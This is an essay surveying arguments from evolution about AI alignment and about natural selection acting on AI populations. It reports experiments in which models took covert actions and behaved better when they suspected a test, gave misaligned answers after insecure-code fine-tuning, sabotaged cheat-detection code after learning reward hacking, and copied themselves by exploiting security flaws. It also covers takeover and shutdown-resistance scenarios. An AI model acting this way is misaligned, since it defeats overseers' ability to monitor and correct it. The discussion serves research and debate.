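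A reader answered that without language none of these channels can carry general knowledge about the world, which is a good but limited reply. Another reader pointed out that people had language and culture for tens of thousands of years before farming set off a second acceleration, which Pope's mechanism doesn't obviously explain. Kulveit also noticed a blocked channel in AI. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, the explanation didn't carry over to a new chat.

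Pope holds that if we understand why something happened, and the cause is absent from AI, we should stop citing the case. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. He argues that if humans had taken millions of years to build a civilisation and had consciously pursued inclusive fitness throughout, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so what actually happened must be at least weak evidence for concern.

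Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong unless Pope's explanation is complete and certain, and Kulveit gives good reasons to think it isn't. But Pope has greatly weakened the argument that AI abilities will leap suddenly because human abilities did. He accepts that AI could still advance very fast if AIs take over AI research or gather their own training data. He expects alignment to survive this, because he can't see any of eleven recent technical advances ruining any of eight existing alignment techniques. Mowshowitz answers that those advances all left models at a broadly similar level of ability, and that the worry was always about much more capable models.

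### The genome as code

A brain's learning over a lifetime may be a better model of AI training than evolution is. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model, so engineers take the place of evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can master any subject a human can.) Byrnes argues that automated search is good at producing things that take little compute to run and are too complicated to design, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people write them by hand.

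Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was an awkward case for his argument. It learned, in a sense, while it read its input, and gradient descent had produced that ability without anyone designing it. Byrnes didn't think this sort of learning would be enough for AGI. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the exception matters more now, and the evolutionary analogy still has some force.

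Pope, who adopted the same comparison, points out that there are billions of human lives to study and only one evolution of humans. In 2022 he gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in forecasting an AI's values and evolution about 4 per cent, though he later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI models. He and Alex Turner, another AI researcher, also argue that evolution had no opportunity to select people for wanting inclusive fitness. If brains form values by strengthening the thoughts that lead to reward, nobody can come to value something they have never thought of. No ancestral human thought of inclusive fitness, so there was no variation in how much people valued it for selection to act on.

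The new analogy is only moderately reassuring, because people don't simply maximise their brain's reward either. Most people wouldn't press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry as strongly as possible but killed someone they love. Pope calls this a case of inner misalignment, because people keep the values they formed while learning instead of pursuing the reward that formed them. But the gap between people's values and their brain's reward is much narrower than the gap between human desires and inclusive fitness. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs and was then given great power probably wouldn't create a future without dogs.

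So we should expect an AI to value things that resemble what earned it reward. Whether that is good depends on the reward. One of Pope's readers asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people, and Pope agreed that it would probably learn values very different from ours because its innate rewards are different. Human children reliably learn to love dogs and friends partly because of reward circuitry that evolution took a very long time to produce, and AI developers have to supply their own substitute. Another reader objected that nobody chose a target for human learning, so we can't conclude from humans having human values that learners hit their targets. That objection seems fair. The analogy is more informative about how values form than about whether a designer will get the values she wants.

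### A designer and her humans

In 2025 Byrnes told a story about such a designer, a demigod named Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sweet food. She tests them in the Africa of that time, adjusts a few settings, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them and Adderall to alter their attention. She made them enjoy the view from high places so that they would spot food and danger, but they are sitting indoors exploring video game landscapes.

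Ev writes the code herself, so Pope's objections to the evolution analogy don't apply to her. She is surprised because humans kept changing their own circumstances. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people come up with ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on them, with each round creating options that Ev never tested. If she went away for another 100,000 years, she would presumably be even more surprised when she returned, whereas Pope treats the human leap as a single event.

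Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, takes the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He argues that it is usually much easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one. Developers can therefore teach an AI preferences about things that neither they nor the AI can yet do, so the AI will already have those preferences when it gains the abilities. A reader of Byrnes's story added that Ev specified her wishes with a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of accounts of what people liked, regretted and condemned.

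Millidge's argument works well for an AI's knowledge of what people want but less well for its motivation, since an AI could predict our objections accurately without caring about them. Byrnes thinks part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and this seems right. Millidge's picture fits if people check each new idea and restate their preferences as they go, but if AIs run the loop by themselves for a long time, developers are in Ev's position.

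In early 2025, Byrnes believed that no public model could run the loop to any significant degree, so people still had to pick out the good ideas and build on them. He noted that mathematicians had developed their whole subject without proof-checking software, by judging for themselves what made sense, and he thought AIs couldn't do this. Results from 2026 count against that, at least in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well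 efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

This doesn't show that models can do the same in business or military strategy, where answers are harder to check, or that they permanently absorb what they discover, which Byrnes also required. But he expected trained values to come under strain once AIs could make discoveries unaided, and AIs are now making important ones in mathematics.

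### Strange motives and safe behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument from evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training will leave an AI with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour. They expect that at least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, so the AI will always gain a little from taking more matter and energy, and people will be an obstacle to this.

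They accept that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but think the difference makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, but a genome that small couldn't hold complete instructions for faking friendliness, so it was simpler to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store a vast number of separate patterns, so it has much less need to make an AI friendly in order to make it seem friendly. In their view, training on human writing doesn't help, because a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

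The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are early in training, before developers try to shape their motives, whereas early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness while evolution was shaping theirs. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a model that knows what honesty is may still not be honest, but its motives are more likely to be built partly from that concept. The drunkenness comparison doesn't remove this difference from the human case, because it shows only that a model can understand friendliness without being friendly, not that later training will fail to connect the two.

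Carlsmith's main reply accepts that AIs may well end up with strange motives. He argues that such motives are fatal mostly in an AI that we would trust to reshape the whole future according to its own goals, and that we should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely. Such an AI needs a firm tendency to refuse certain actions. For example, it should refuse to tell a lie now even if that means it will tell five lies later. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it recognises cats in a very unhuman way and an adversary can fool it. An open-ended drive also doesn't by itself lead an AI to attempt takeover. The AI must want power enough to outweigh its reluctance and the risk of failure, and Carlsmith thinks the book assumes that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI.

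He concedes that an AI pursuing a long-term goal under a ban on lying will tend to look for a harmful route that doesn't involve lying, and that the more options it has, the more likely it is to find one. He also considers it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs smarter than humans whose motives are alien to us. His reply is therefore most convincing for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with alignment research before anyone builds stronger ones.

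### Evidence from current models

Soares said in advance that we would learn little from a model's skill at answering moral questions, and that sceptics would probably remain sceptical until it was too late. Carlsmith complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence while ignoring good behaviour. Experiments from 2025 produced some examples of both.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as hiding information or secretly breaking instructions. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3, one of the two models. This favours Carlsmith and Millidge, since the training carried over to unfamiliar situations. But the models' reasoning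 often mentioned the possibility of a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the model had apparently learned something like ill will, not just a habit of writing bad code. This supports Carlsmith's view that human concepts organise a model's motives, but it is also evidence against the hope that good values, once trained in, would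 be hard to dislodge. Developers cannot always find the cause by inspecting the data. Qureshi, summarising the work of Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, warns that when developers train one model on another's output, the new model can acquire unwanted traits even after they remove everything that looks wrong.

The result closest to Soares's prediction comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in chats,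 but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, much as the maze agent failed outside the cases used in its training. Safety training on a wider range of situations helped. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks also helped, since it still cheated but no longer went on to sabotage.

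## Whether AIs shaped by selection would treat humans as kin

In those experiments, training changed how a single model behaved. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, considers a whole population of AIs, as companies and governments copy some systems and drop others. The argument about training uses evolution only as a precedent, whereas Hendrycks argues that natural selection will literally act on AIs. This could happen without any inner misalignment. Even if training always gave developers exactly the AI they wanted, some developers would want ruthless AIs, and those might spread faster than the others.

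Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Something behaves "selfishly" here if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner. An AI that takes over someone's job is selfish too, even if it has no concept of a person. Hendrycks also calls an AI selfish if it makes sacrifices for similar AIs but not for humans, since it still helps its own kind of information to spread. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because it covers ordinary automation as well as an AI that resists being switched off.

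### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require DNA, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Chrome attracted users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft's replacement for Internet Explorer uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

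AIs vary because different users adapt them to different tasks. Developers can easily retain a model's traits by copying it exactly or building the next version from it. Even a developer who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses designs and data that worked before. AIs differ in fitness because customers adopt cheaper or more accurate ones.

Harmful traits can also raise fitness. Suppose one company instructs its AI not to break the law, and another instructs its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies may copy it. Or suppose one AI is easy to switch off, while a company relies on another so much in its daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The second is more likely to be running a year later, whatever its designers intended.

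AIs can clearly meet the three conditions. But the conditions don't determine how strong selection will be or which traits it will favour, so the second premise needs a separate argument.

### Why cooperation might leave humans out

One objection is that evolution also produces cooperation. Vampire bats give blood to group members that failed to feed that night, and worker bees die defending the hive. Hendrycks replies that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

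One mechanism is reciprocity, in which an animal helps others that are likely to return the favour, or helps in order to gain a good reputation. It works only while both sides have something to offer. People cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, and AIs far more capable than humans might gain as little from us as we do from ravens. Another mechanism is group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. For this to protect humans, mixed groups of humans and AIs would have to do better than groups made only of AIs, and they would lose once the humans slowed them down. Competition between groups can also make their members vicious to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

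Hendrycks also considers kin selection. Under Hamilton's rule, rb > c, selection favors helping when relatedness (r) times the benefit to the recipient (b) exceeds the helper's reproductive loss (c). If an AI's relatedness to humans is zero, selection would not favor helping them at any loss to itself, however large the benefit to them. If relatedness is one, as between identical copies, selection favors helping whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. For example, an AI might be able to use some computing power to make ten more copies of itself. If it instead gives that computing power to an existing copy that can make eleven, its variant ends up with one more copy than if the AI had copied itself. If it uses the computing power to save human lives and gets nothing in return, its variant ends up with ten fewer, however many people it saves.

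Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that kin selection happens only when the cost–benefit ratio is greater than relatedness. Dividing both sides of rb > c by b gives c/b < r, so the ratio must be less than relatedness. With r at zero, the correct rule supports his conclusion that kin selection would not lead AIs to make sacrifices for humans. The backwards version would imply the opposite, because any help that had a cost would satisfy it.

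Hendrycks adds that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. That is true of overall similarity, but relatedness (r) excludes whatever a whole population shares, such as the DNA common to all humans. So AIs' similarity to one another doesn't by itself show that selection would make them favour one another.

### Relatedness among copies

Relatedness is relative to the population average, and rearranging Levin and Grafen's formula gives

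r = (q − p)/(1 − p),

where p is the share of the population that has the variant and q is the chance that the recipient has it. Suppose that 60 per cent of all AI agents are copies of one model. If each copy helps whichever agent it happens to meet, q is also 0.6 and r is zero, even though most of the agents it helps are identical to it. If copies tend to work alongside one another, so that 80 per cent of the agents they help are copies, r is 0.2/0.4, or one half. If they can recognise one another and help nobody else, r is one.

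Kin selection requires more than identical weights (the learned parameters of a model). Models must also direct their help disproportionately to their copies, and rival models must become relatively less common as a result. If a single model ran everywhere, there would be no variants for selection to act on. Kin selection should matter most where several different models compete and each can recognise its own copies.

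What AIs inherit is also less clear than what animals inherit. Full siblings have the same one-half chance of sharing almost any rare gene, so one measure of relatedness covers nearly the whole genome. The parts of an AI can spread separately. Two agents can have the same weights and different instructions, or different weights and much the same training data. Each part then has its own relatedness, and a tendency to help copies can spread by kin selection only if the copies share the part that produces it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that companies constantly borrow features from competitors, which mixes their AIs' lineages and weakens the comparison with ordinary natural selection. But borrowing can also spread a trait further, as in Evans's work on models trained on another model's output.

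The benefit in Hamilton's rule must also consist of extra copies. If one agent covers up another's mistakes, the variant they share gains only if the company then runs more copies of their model. A manager who notices the cover-up may switch to a competitor's model, and favouring copies would then have reduced the variant's fitness.

Language models share a great deal of information with humans because they learn from human writing, but nearly all of them share it, so it gives no model an advantage over another. For relatedness to humans (r) to be above zero, some models would need a disposition that other models lack and that the humans they help also have. Helping those humans would then have to put more of that disposition into later models, perhaps because developers train those models on what the humans write. This could happen, but one person's writing is a tiny part of the training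 data, so Hendrycks is probably right that r is close to zero.

An AI can still gain by helping humans, because humans decide which AIs to copy. If good service leads a customer to order ten more copies, helping has increased the AI's own reproduction, so c is negative and the help spreads even when r is zero. Hendrycks's kin argument therefore removes only one of the two reasons selection might favour AIs that help us, and the other remains for as long as humans control the copying.

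### Experiments on models that favour models

Language models already favour machine-written text in some situations. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. They warned that such a bias could unfairly marginalise human workers. The final version (2025) covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 films. The same five models wrote the machine descriptions and made the choices. Depending on the model, they preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time. Human judges did so only 36 per cent of the time, so the machine-written descriptions were not better by human standards.

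Kin selection would imply a more specific preference, with each model favouring its own copies over its rivals. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the same data. After allowing for how popular each model's writing was with all the models, and for how strongly each model preferred machine-written text in general, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 14 per cent of the time. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points, but it could easily have missed one of three or less, and it included no model released after 2024.

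Other experiments that Żatuchin cites give mixed results. Awuni and colleagues (2026) had models judge answers from various model families, but never answers they had written themselves, and found that the models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, one their own and one from another model. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

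Even a consistent preference for relatives would count as kin selection only if it varied between models, passed to later models, and had spread because it led to more copies of the models that had it. None of these experiments tests that. When Meta's Llama picks a product because GPT-4 described it, for example, the seller benefits, but the choice doesn't lead to more copies of Llama. There is also a simpler explanation for the preference. Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher scores to text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and models with similar training presumably find one another's writing predictable. Chen and colleagues found that putting both answers into the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

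If companies let such models choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write without AI will be at a disadvantage, whether the bias comes from kin selection or from a preference for familiar prose.

### Whether humans are the breeders

Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many gentle animals. People often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich use this example as their main objection to Hendrycks. They think Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include dog breeding, but reaches a conclusion that follows only if selection is blind, with nobody choosing. An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, AIs were fully domesticated in 2024, because people decided which ones to develop, release and discard.

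Hendrycks anticipated this objection. Developers under competitive pressure select for traits that keep them in business, which may not be the traits they would choose without that pressure. If breeding out selfishness makes one developer's AIs perform worse, another developer can choose not to do it. Selection also does little to remove individuals that behave well only when watched. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, but both persist because many people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

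Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can make a technology safer if customers and regulators demand safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. As for deceit, they argue that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deceit can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair point, but training might make an AI selfish first, much as it led to sabotage in Anthropic's cheating experiment, and selection would then only have to preserve the selfishness that testers missed.

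The domestication objection shows that Lewontin's conditions don't imply selfishness, but it doesn't show that AIs will be safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, noting that an army could breed AIs to be lethal. It is also easier to notice that a dog bites than to notice that an AI only appears useful.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Boudry responded that they had overstated how close ecosystem scenarios are. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge very complex AIs only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected dogs in the same way for millennia without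 understanding genetics. This is true, but one bad dog could never do much damage. Boudry also claims that a deployed model's spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, because companies keep the models that customers like, and a model can win customers by misleading them.

Both sides agree that AIs would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without permission and competing for computing power. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws in the host computers. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution. But once such copies were loose, partial control could make matters worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that imperfect attempts to control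 AI reproduction select for traits that help AIs escape. Humans would also no longer decide which AIs to copy, so AIs would lose that reason to help us, and with r near zero, kin selection would not give them another.

To prevent this, Hendrycks recommends safety research, including ways to inspect an AI's internal workings and an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions. He also recommends regulation and international cooperation to reduce competitive pressure, and would withhold rights from AIs for the next several decades so that people can still decide which ones survive. Finally, he proposes helping AIs with different goals band together against any that seek too much power, although such a coalition might turn on humans.
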